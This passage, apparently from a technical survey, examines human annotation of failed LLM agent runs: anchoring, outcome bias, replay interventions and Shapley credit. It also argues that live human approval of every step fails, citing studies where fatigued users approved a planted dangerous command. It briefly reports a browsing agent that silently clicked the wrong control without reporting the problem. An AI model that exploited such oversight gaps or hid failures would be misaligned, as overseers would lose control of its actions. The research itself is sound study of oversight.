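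People caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they had to find by applying the rules for what counted as emissions. Majority voting would make this worse, because if three people each independently miss such an error 69% of the time, at least two of them miss it about 77% of the time.

People with a sceptical view of AI were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher (68% against 66%).

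Developers can have annotators record the right answers without discouraging corrections by asking them to enter the figure whether they accept or reject the page reader's. Both verdicts then take the same amount of work. If annotators copy the figure from the report before they see the page reader's answer, that answer can't influence them.

Anchoring may be weaker among people who know the subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance on automated advice in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the task. However, two studies did find the bias in experts, so expertise does not remove the risk.

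Suggestions also have benefits. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), people reported more than 60% less exhaustion when they had a model's labels and explanations, though there were only nine participants. The best compromise seems to be to show the model's output only after the annotator has made a first judgement, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does. Experts then review the disagreements, and in several cases the model had found something that the first annotators had overlooked.

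People who label traces aren't always shielded from a model's suggestions. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), an LLM first proposed the regions of a long search log that might contain the error, and one annotator checked the proposals. Nobody labelled the same log independently, so the labels can't show how often the annotator would have chosen a different region. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) had a person review agents' traces without seeing the LLM judge's verdict, to prevent anchoring. But it also describes the review files as containing a model's evaluation, so it's unclear how blind the review was. A developer who needs suggestions to keep the work manageable can withhold them from a random tenth of the runs and compare the labels with those from the other runs.

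### Annotators who ask a language model

An annotator can also get suggestions from an LLM without the developer knowing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they thought an LLM had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI on the survey itself.

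The 44 researchers relied most on two signs, an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of them. Others noticed near-identical answers from different workers, or leftover formatting marks. None of these signs is proof, except perhaps the formatting marks, but nine researchers knew that workers had used AI because the workers told them. Common precautions were warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste. Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning can give workers the idea of using AI, and that blocking copy and paste works only as long as getting round it takes more effort than it saves.

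The survey covers written answers, and most of its warning signs disappear when an annotator only clicks "faulty" or "fine". Asking for written reasons would bring some of them back. The developer can also have several LLMs label the same items and look for annotators who repeat one model's unusual mistakes, since agreement on correct labels is not evidence of copying. These signs can still be wrong, and a false accusation costs an honest worker their pay. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions because of signs like these. Dropping the suspect labels but still paying for them is fairer. For the labels that will test an LLM judge, a small group working in a supervised session is safer, because labels that come from a model would make the judge look better than it is.

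### Background and expertise

Groups of annotators can differ because one group does worse work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers, with copy and paste disabled and checks for bots. They agreed with the original human labels less often than LLMs did, and their agreement stayed low even on tasks where the other human annotators agreed well with each other. If the task is to apply a written definition, annotators like these add error, and testing them on items with known answers before hiring would identify some of them.

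Other differences reflect what people know or value. Munir and colleagues cite research finding that annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group, and that men's views of which streets were safe missed the risks that women perceived. Correcting the women's ratings towards the average would be a mistake. A larger sample of men would not help either, because it would only measure men's views more precisely.

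The formula for error assumes a single true value, so for such questions the developer has to decide whose judgement counts as true. "Is this fair?", asked of the paragraph about the disputed reservoir, could mean fair to residents, to the water company or to a neutral journalist. Naming the group in the instructions and recruiting annotators from it makes the question specific enough to answer. If two groups matter, their scores should stay separate, because an average of 3 can mean that everybody found the paragraph acceptable or that half of them hated it.

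### Knowing that the run failed

Annotators who diagnose failures usually know how the run ended, and that can change how they judge the earlier decisions. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias, where people who know the outcome think it was more likely all along, from outcome bias, where they think a decision was worse because it turned out badly.

Psychologists Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, and *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated their experiment. Participants rated a doctor's decision to operate on a heart patient on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation had an 8% risk of death and succeeded, and 0.88 when it had a 2% risk and the patient died. Participants therefore rated the decision lower after a death, even though that operation was safer.

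The three experts who labelled Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) saw only failed runs. So did the 22 computer science students who labelled 1,140 failures for *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), and they could also see the verdict of the program that had marked each run. Since every annotator knew the run had failed, we can't tell from these labels how much that knowledge affected their judgments.

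Annotators need to know the outcome to judge how important a part was, but knowing it biases their judgement of the part's quality. If the planner sends the search tool to the national statistics office and the office has no figures for the town, the plan looks foolish in hindsight, although it may have been reasonable given what the planner knew. A successful outcome can also mislead annotators. *Beyond Final Answers* reports that traces were particularly hard to judge when an agent used the wrong tool and happened to get the right result.

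The developer can have annotators label each step's quality using only the trace up to that point, in a mixture of successful and failed runs, and then show them the ending and have them judge each step's importance. To measure how much knowing the ending biases the quality labels, the developer can show half of the annotators the ending at the start and compare how many steps each half marks as faulty.

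### Blaming the most visible step

The symptom of a failure attracts annotators' attention even when its cause is much earlier. The traces in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps come after the step finally labeled as the cause. In one trace, an agent planning a trip treats a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later checks repeat the mistake, and one corrects an error in the food budget but not the hotel price. An annotator who started at the end could easily blame the checks.

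When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Some of these gaps may reflect different views about who was responsible, so the figures don't measure how often people blamed a symptom. Agreement can be higher on other material. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between two people looking for the earliest decisive error in coding runs, which were about a third as long on average.

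Precise rules can make annotators less likely to blame the step where an error becomes visible. Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded any step that only carries out, passes on or exposes an earlier error. If one agent follows a faulty instruction from another, annotators blame the instruction. *SearchAuditor* has a similar rule for bad search results. If the search was wrong, annotators mark the step that requested it. Otherwise, they mark the first step that misread or misused the result. In the research assistant, a query naming the wrong town would be the planner's or search tool's error, while taking the 2024 column from the right page would be the page reader's.

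The labelling form can also reduce bias. For *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, annotators began with a briefing on the difference between symptoms and causes. They confirmed the final symptom, traced back to the earliest step that introduced the error, and recorded their evidence, confidence and what the agent should have done. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has separate fields for the step that caused the failure and the step where the agent first recognised it, so annotators can record the obvious step without entering it as the cause.

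Reading the whole trace also matters. Sun and colleagues required annotators to review every screenshot, thought and action, not only the final screen, before judging a run. A developer can check for bias toward visible errors by calculating what share of blamed steps contain the first error message. A high share doesn't prove bias, but those labels are worth sending to a second annotator or testing by changing the blamed step and resuming the run.

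### Preferring one's own strategy

Experts who would have solved a task differently may mark a reasonable step as a mistake. In and colleagues consider such differences legitimate, and gave their experts no guidance on strategy so that the differences would show.

That choice works well for studying how experts disagree but poorly for deciding whether a planner works. Suppose one expert marks as faulty 70% of the plans that start at the statistics office but only 10% of those that start at the water company, although the two kinds succeed equally often. The labels then reflect that expert's habits more than the planner's quality. Comparing success rates this way is a useful test for this bias, provided the two kinds of plan were tried on similar questions.

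The wording of the question can reduce the bias. "What would you have done?" invites personal preference, while "Could a competent researcher have chosen this, knowing only what the planner knew?" allows for several good plans. Annotators who answer no are also asked to name the rule or fact that makes the step wrong. Sometimes the preference is a real requirement. If the town's engineers trust only the water company's own figures, the assistant makes a mistake by starting anywhere else, and the guidelines should state that this is the engineers' standard.

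## Testing importance labels by changing the run

An annotator who marks a step as important is claiming that the run would have ended differently if that step had gone differently. Clear rules can make annotators agree more often about such claims, but a developer can also test a claim by restoring the system to the moment before the step, substituting a different action and letting the system carry on. This test, called an intervention, can show that an importance label is wrong even when every annotator agreed on it.

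### The decisive error as an experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote their definition of the decisive error as an experiment of this kind. They write a run τ as a sequence of states and actions, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*. The result *Z*(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run in which agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace *a*ₜ with a correct action, keep every earlier step as it was, and continue from there to get a new run, τ′. The mistake is decisive if

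*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one gets the label.

The definition leaves open what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means correcting every later mistake too, no mistakes remain, so correcting the first one always leads to success, even if it was harmless. The earliest decisive error would then always be the first mistake. The definition separates harmful mistakes from harmless ones only if the system continues by itself after the correction. The experts who labelled Who&When worked from the logs, so they neither corrected the later actions nor let the system continue, and had to imagine how the corrected run would end.

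A system that continues by itself may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so one rerun can't settle the matter. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare two success rates:

effect of a fix = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The agent continues from the same restored step five times with the correction and five times without it. The rate without the correction serves as a placebo, since those runs are restarted in the same way but not corrected.

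They built a simulated back office for an online shop and kept 62 runs that failed reliably. When they restarted these runs just before the agent's first irreversible action, only 3.5% of attempts succeeded on average. When they instead restarted at a random step and replayed the agent's own action as a placebo, without correcting anything, 27.7% succeeded. So if a developer corrects a labelled step once and the run succeeds, the success may be due to chance rather than evidence that the label was right.

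### Removing components one at a time

The developer can test a whole component the same way, by running the assistant on 100 stored questions with and without the page reader and treating the drop in accuracy as the page reader's importance. Some components, such as the planner, can't be removed, so the developer has to replace them with a simple default. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) introduces *CapaBench*, which swaps an agent's default modules for test variants in this way. The measured importance then depends on how good the default is.

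Removing one component at a time is misleading when two components do the same job. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which is about crediting a model's alternative answers during training, calls this problem "mutual masking". Suppose the assistant needs the calculator and can get the town's figures from either the page reader or the search tool's snippets. It still succeeds when only one of these sources is removed, so each gets an importance of zero. A developer who trusted those scores and deleted both sources would have an assistant that always failed.

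The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging a component's contribution over all combinations of the others. Imagine adding the three components one by one, in each of the six possible orders, and noting what each adds when it joins. The page reader turns failure into success only if the calculator is already there and the snippets aren't, which happens in one order out of six, so its value is 1/6. The snippets also get 1/6. The calculator makes the difference in the other four orders and gets 4/6. In general, for *n* components,

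φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of components that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of the set and *v* is the system's success rate with those components. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

*Compositional RL* (2026) gives the standard argument for this formula, which is that no other rule satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the value of the full system, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes any outcome gets no credit, and each part's shares add when two games are combined. These conditions make the division of credit consistent, but they don't establish whether a developer should care about the average over all combinations, most of which will never be deployed.

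The number of runs is also a problem. Five components have 2⁵ = 32 combinations and 20 have 1,048,576, so testing each combination on 100 questions takes 3,200 runs for five components and more than 100 million for 20. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which scores an agent's tools, samples some of the combinations instead. Adding 20 components one at a time in 200 random orders would require testing at most about 3,800 combinations. If a component's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.3, its estimated value would have a standard error of about 0.02.

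*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did the full calculation for an agent built on a small model with 8 billion parameters, running all 32 combinations of tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, tool use had a value of 0.194 and planning −0.057, so adding a planner made the agent worse on average. The five values sum to 0.24, the accuracy of the agent with all five components. A version with only tools, reasoning and reflection scored 0.43. Each accuracy is a rough estimate from 100 questions, but the gap is large, and a developer who tested only the full system would not have found it.

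Shapley values for components are averages over many requests, so they don't identify the step that ruined a particular run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies similar ideas within one run. It draws a new action for a single step from the same model, measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, and uses a Shapley estimate where steps interact. Interactions matter, as *VERSE* showed by planting faults in successful coding runs. A single fault made 35.7% of the runs fail. In a separate test, pairs of faults made 81.0% fail, more than either fault in a pair did alone.

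### Which earlier sentence mattered

Interventions can also be used to measure how well people judge importance by reading. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* for the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solve 15 GSM8K problems, and treated each sentence of the reasoning as a step.

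To test whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the later sentence again. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, to keep random variation from changing the result. Another LLM rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded those in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

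Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target when the researchers removed it. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. One problem was to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though many readers would choose the earlier sentence that states the 60 metres.

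Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

Agreement among participants wasn't a sign of accuracy either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right only 42% of the time according to the abstract, or 40% according to the results section. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time. An annotation project would have treated the labels from those 25 questions as its most reliable.

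The result may not carry over to a pipeline because of how the test was designed. The problems were easy, and the models solved all of them. The question already gives the length of a sprint, so deleting a sentence that repeats it removes no information. This is another case of mutual masking, and a reader who says that the 60 metres mattered is right about the arithmetic even though the test counts that answer as wrong. The test also measured whether the next sentence changed, not whether the final answer did. Without "let me break this down", the model started by asking what it should find first, which could still lead to the same answer.

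In the research assistant, many dependencies are easier to see. The calculator receives only 8.0 and 6.8, both from the page reader, so an annotator can trace its inputs. The planner is closer to Levy and colleagues' case, because it is a language model that reads a long context and writes the next decision, and an annotator can only guess which part of the context influenced that decision. Real diagnosis is harder than their test in one respect, because there are dozens of candidate steps instead of four. The study is good evidence against inferring what influenced a model from a plausible story about its text. It provides little evidence about whether an engineer can find the step where the page reader copied the wrong column.

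### Editing failed runs and starting again

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned to intervention in *DoVer* after checking human labels of failed agent runs. They reviewed 29 Who&When cases from GAIA questions and found the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own possible error. In five, it was unclear whether the agent that gave an instruction or the one that carried it out was responsible. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

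One run shows the first two. The agents tried to reach an old web page by scrolling, then by using a calendar, then by guessing the pattern of its address. During the second attempt, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. An annotator giving a single label has to choose one agent and one attempt.

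On the 15 cases with clearer labels, GPT-5 chose the labelled step 53% of the time, compared with 7% on the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. The gap suggests that models looked worse on this benchmark than they were, but it doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. Long, confusing logs are hard for people to label and for models to diagnose, and the reviewers may have been more willing to doubt a label when the models had chosen a different step.

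DoVer replaces the label with an experiment. An LLM splits the failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, the LLM proposes a faulty step and writes an edit to either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. The system restores a saved checkpoint, applies the edit and reruns the task from there three times. If at least two of the three reruns succeed, the diagnosis counts as validated. If the agents carried out the edit but made little progress, it counts as refuted. If they failed to carry out the edit, the test is inconclusive.

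| Failed runs from | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other easy GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, school mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The diagnoses missing from the three web-question rows were partly validated, meaning the edit brought the agents closer to the answer. GPT-4o ran the agents and proposed the edits, so a current model would probably do better on all four sets.

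In one refuted case, a question about a Florida train, the LLM blamed the browsing agent for not finding a data file. When told to open the file, the agent did so, as it had in the original run, and failed again. In one inconclusive case, an agent needed to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, editing the instructions solved three previously inconclusive cases. An inconclusive test can therefore reveal a missing capability that a label blaming one step would not have shown.

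DoVer doesn't subtract a placebo success rate, so its success rates may include reruns that would have succeeded without any edit. Two methods that asked the system to criticise and revise its finished answer rescued none of the 26 failed runs in the second row, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the 17.6%. But those methods started from the end of the run, and an agent restarted in the middle has more chances to recover.

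### Labels that survive the test

The strongest evidence for human importance labels comes from *TrajAudit*, the study of coding runs in which the two annotators had a kappa of 0.78. *TrajAudit* drew 30 of its 102 labelled runs at random. In each one, the annotators corrected the marked step without looking at the reference solution, and the agent resumed from there. All 30 runs succeeded. If the true success rate were 90%, this would happen only about 4% of the time.

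The researchers started with 500 runs and discarded those with ambiguous tasks, tests that checked unstated requirements or more than one failing test. The remaining failures were unusually likely to have one clear cause. The researchers also report no control in which the agent resumed without a correction. An annotator who replaces flawed reasoning with a correct diagnosis gives the agent a large hint, which might also have rescued the run if given at a neighbouring step. The test shows that the marked step lay on a path to the failure and that the run could still be saved there, but, as the researchers say, it doesn't show that the step was the only cause.

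This result doesn't contradict the reruns by Shen and colleagues, in which an agent's chance of success did not drop at half of the steps a person had marked. Those reruns corrected nothing, and correcting a step can help a run succeed even if the chance of success did not drop there.

Annotators can also agree on messier runs. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three people independently mark the earliest point in each of 536 failed runs where someone could have acted on visible evidence. All three chose the same point in 73.88% of runs, and at least two did in 95.90%. That is far more agreement than In and colleagues found, perhaps because Luan and colleagues asked for only this one point rather than every mistake.

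A November 2026 comparison is less favourable to the labels. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of each failure, which they define as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. The origin matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of 88 Who&When runs. It came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it came earlier, the mistake was usually already in a plan or a list of assumed facts, and the agent acted on it at the labelled step.

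The label for the decisive step can be right even if the failure originated earlier. If the planner writes down a false assumption at step 1 and the page reader could still have exposed it at step 9, an annotator can reasonably name step 9 as the place to save the run. The labels are harder to defend in the 11 cases where the failure originated after the labelled step. In most of these, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. Those labels are probably wrong by the formal definition.

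The origins aren't a firm standard either. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, marked them by reading each log, and nobody reran the agents to test them. A text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, showed that 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One (45%) ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a call. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the failure is labelled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator. Correcting that agent's step might not have changed the result if the filter had still stopped the run.

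### Where intervention fails

A failed run can have more than one step that passes the test for a decisive error. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, steps 34 and 43 both did. The agent was compensating a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because the final email was missing something. Thirteen LLMs each proposed one replacement action. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which worked in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and made things worse, with no successes compared with three for the placebo.

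In theory, choosing the earliest decisive error settles such ties, but the rule is hard to apply. To show that step 34 is the earliest, someone would have to try a good correction at every earlier step, and a correction that fails may just have been a poor one. A correction that gives too much help can also make a step look decisive when it wasn't. If the replacement at step 1 includes exactly where the planner should look, it will rescue almost any run. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by deleting free-text explanations from the replacement action, so that it can't pass a whole plan to the agent.

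Other failures cannot be fixed by correcting a single step. In the VERSE study, one corrected step rescued 50.3% of 298 failed coding runs, and allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied a stricter test to simulated customer service for airlines and shops. They looked for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. By convention, the label for such a run marks the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without using the content of the run, therefore matched between 67% and 96% of the labels in the datasets they examined.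 On the failures with a step they could verify, the rule did little better than chance.

Chance limits what a few reruns can show. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks from the start at temperature 0, the same failure came back 67.97% of the time. Most of the other reruns failed in a different way, since the best of three methods that restart the whole task rescued only 6.90% of the runs within three attempts. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and intervening there rescued 20.15% in a single attempt.

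Five attempts on each side, as in Canale and Soulis's study, are too few to settle one label. Even with five attempts on each side for each of the 62 runs, Canale and Soulis found no reliable difference between any two of their 13 LLMs. Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 28% takes about 73 attempts on each side, by the usual standard of a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Checking one step would therefore take nearly 150 runs of the research assistant, while an expert would have marked it in about 22 minutes. The VERSE researchers used a safeguard that needs fewer runs, counting a repair only if it worked twice. If an uncorrected restart succeeded 28% of the time, two successes in a row would still occur by luck about 8% of the time.

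Some actions can't be replayed. Luan and colleagues feed the system its recorded tool results up to the chosen step, which they note works only if they can reset, isolate or restore everything outside the system. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. For the research assistant, which mostly reads, the developer can save every page it fetches and replay from the saved copies, but a corrected planner may ask for a page that wasn't saved. An agent that sends emails or moves money needs a simulated outbox or bank before anyone can rerun it safely.

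Even a perfect replay produces a new outcome that must be judged. In Canale and Soulis's shop, a program checks every refund to the cent, and coding tasks have tests to check the result. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method that finds and repairs faulty steps, reruns code and mathematics problems to check its repairs, but on web browsing tasks it uses an LLM to predict the outcome from the edited record. Ma, Zhang and colleagues could check final answers on their web questions, but they used GPT-5 to decide whether the agents had carried out an edit and how much progress the agents had made.

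For the disputed reservoir, no program can determine whether a different plan would have led to a fairer paragraph. The developer can rerun the assistant several times from the original planning step and several times from the corrected one, then have annotators rate only the quality of each paragraph, without knowing which plan produced it. The difference between the two sets of ratings measures the importance of the step.

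## Why people cannot judge every step while the system runs

Annotators who rate the paragraphs from a rerun can take their time, but a verdict given while the system runs has to arrive before the assistant's next step. People could in principle supply those verdicts, but they would have to be at their screens day and night.

### 200,000 verdicts a day

The assistant serves 10,000 requests a day and takes 20 steps on each. Suppose a crowdworker judges each step in 30 seconds for $0.10, which is what Ban and colleagues estimated for checking a passage. The developer may also want the assistant to produce several versions of each step and keep the best one. These are the totals for one version and for four:

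| | One version per step | Four versions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per day | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Working hours per day | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Eight-hour shifts per day | 208 | 833 |
| Cost per day | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| People judging at any moment | 69 | 278 |
| Extra wait per request, if someone is always free | 10 minutes | 21 minutes |

The number of people judging at any moment comes from Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues:

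average number of people busy = arrival rate × time per judgement.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 200,000 steps a day is 2.31 steps a second. Multiplying by 30 seconds gives 69.4 people.

But 70 people would not be enough. Steps arrive in bunches, and people cannot use idle time from a quiet minute in a busy one. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, gives the average wait when work arrives at random and the time per judgement varies randomly around its average. With 70 people, a step would wait about 50 seconds before anyone looked at it, and judging would add 27 minutes to a request instead of 10. With 75 people, the wait would fall to about 2 seconds per step.

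Those 75 positions also have to be staffed overnight. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks and has staff to advise them, uses 12-hour shifts, with each person working four days one week and three the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so it takes four employees to fill one position around the clock and 300 to fill 75, not counting holiday cover. Requests also arrive unevenly. If the busiest hour brings twice the average number, 139 people will be busy during it.

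If each step has four versions, four people can judge them at once, but the assistant has to wait for the slowest. Under the same assumptions, the longest of four judgements takes 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 62.5 seconds on average, or about 21 minutes over 20 steps. If one person instead compares the versions in pairs, keeping the better one each time, each step takes three comparisons. At 30 seconds each, that is 30 minutes per request.

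The developer can shorten the wait by running independent steps at the same time. If the assistant reads three pages at once, three people can check the results at once. But a step that uses another step's output has to come after it, so if the longest chain of dependent steps is eight, the wait is still 4 minutes. People still have to check the same number of steps. One call to an LLM judge took 1.3 seconds in Ban and colleagues' tests, so judging every step of a 20-step request one after another would add 26 seconds.

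Thirty seconds is also optimistic. Ban and colleagues' annotators only had to compare one passage with a list of accepted answers. The experts who marked faulty steps for In and colleagues worked at a pace of about 66 seconds a step, or 22 minutes for a 20-step run. At that pace, having one expert check each run would take 3,667 hours a day and cost about $458,000 at $125 an hour.

A rich enough company could pay this. The remaining obstacles are ones that a larger budget would not remove.

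### Judging before the ending

Someone judging steps while the system runs sees only the steps taken so far, so they have to predict how important each one will be. At step 7, they can notice that the value 7.1 belongs to 2024, but they can't know whether the page reader will return to the table at step 11.

People judging a system while it runs also don't know the right answer to the user's question. Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowing the answer helped GPT-4o diagnose failures, using three methods on two groups of runs. With the answer, GPT-4o correctly named the responsible agent more often in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 15.5 percentage points. It correctly named the faulty step more often in three comparisons, less often in two and equally often in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case.

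The method closest to live judging showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time. On short runs, knowing the answer raised its accuracy in naming the step from 15.3% to 25.5%. On long runs, accuracy fell from 8.8% to 7.0% when it knew the answer. GPT-4o is an old model and may not use an answer as a person would, so these figures are weak evidence of how much not knowing the answer handicaps people.

A person can only judge a late step if they know what came before it. In the escape rooms built by Ma and colleagues, when one agent picked the wrong clue, later agents often failed to solve it or to adjust the instrument. Someone who saw only the adjustment would see the error but not its source. If a different person judges each step, each has to review the earlier steps first. A step in a 20-step run has 9.5 earlier steps on average, so taking even 5 seconds to review each one adds about 48 seconds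 per judgement. That raises the number of people busy at any moment from 69 to about 179. One person could follow a request from start to finish instead, but would sit idle whenever the assistant was working.

### Verdicts that change the run

An offline annotator can label 200 runs in any order without changing them. At run time, the assistant retries each rejected step, and somebody has to judge the new attempt. If people reject a share *q* of all attempts, each step needs 1 / (1 − *q*) judgements on average. If they reject one attempt in five, each step needs an average of 1.25 judgements, and the daily total rises from 200,000 to 250,000.

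The assistant could keep working while a person judges each step, and go back if the person rejects one. But if a step takes 5 seconds and a judgment takes 30, the assistant will have started six steps, including the faulty one, by the time it learns of a rejection. With an average of 0.25 rejections for each step it keeps, it would throw away about 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 steps per step kept, and so do 2.5 times the computing that the kept steps need. Working ahead is also unsafe for any step that sends a message or spends money.

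### Users' private data

Some users will ask the research assistant about an illness, a dismissal or a lawsuit, and they may not want a stranger to read each step of the search. Removing names offers only partial protection, because a question about the only doctor in a small town still identifies the doctor.

Developers already restrict their own access for this reason. Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, examined real sessions only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. The developer of the research assistant could ask for similar consent, but it would still need verdicts on the requests of everyone who declined. People who agreed might also ask different kinds of questions from those who declined, so judgements on their requests might not apply to the rest.

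The user is the one person who can always see their own data, so many agents ask users to approve actions before carrying them out. This works for questions about what the user wants, such as whether to email the report to a colleague. It works less well for checking facts, since someone who asks how much a town's water use fell presumably doesn't already know the answer.

### Approving almost everything

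Repeated requests for approval also wear down attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often, but they also give users more to disagree with, so some of the difference reflects how often each needs changing.

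A controlled experiment tested attention more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A crowdworker who spent 30 seconds on each of the research assistant's steps would judge 50 in 25 minutes and 960 in an eight-hour shift. People whose only job is to find errors may stay more alert than programmers who want to get on with their work. The testers also knew that they were not risking their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. Detection rates also vary a great deal with the task, as Beck and colleagues found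 when people checked emissions figures.

In the same experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers had refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5%. A person who reviews every command and has already seen 50 safe ones therefore adds little protection, even behind the automatic check.

Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the prompts or told it not to ask again about running commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Requiring approval for every step may therefore lead to less human judgement than requiring it for a few.

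### Where people do judge live

Some systems do get judgements from people within seconds. VizWiz, which Jeffrey Bigham and colleagues presented in 2010, let blind people photograph something, ask a question about it and hear answers from workers on the web in nearly real time. It saved time by recruiting workers before the questions arrived. *Crowds in Two Seconds*, a 2011 paper by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes a way to gather a group of workers in two seconds. The workers earned a small wage while they waited, and the group could then complete a search task, such as finding the best moment in a short video, in about ten seconds. But each question was short and came from a user who wanted one answer, whereas the research assistant would need 20 verdicts in a row.

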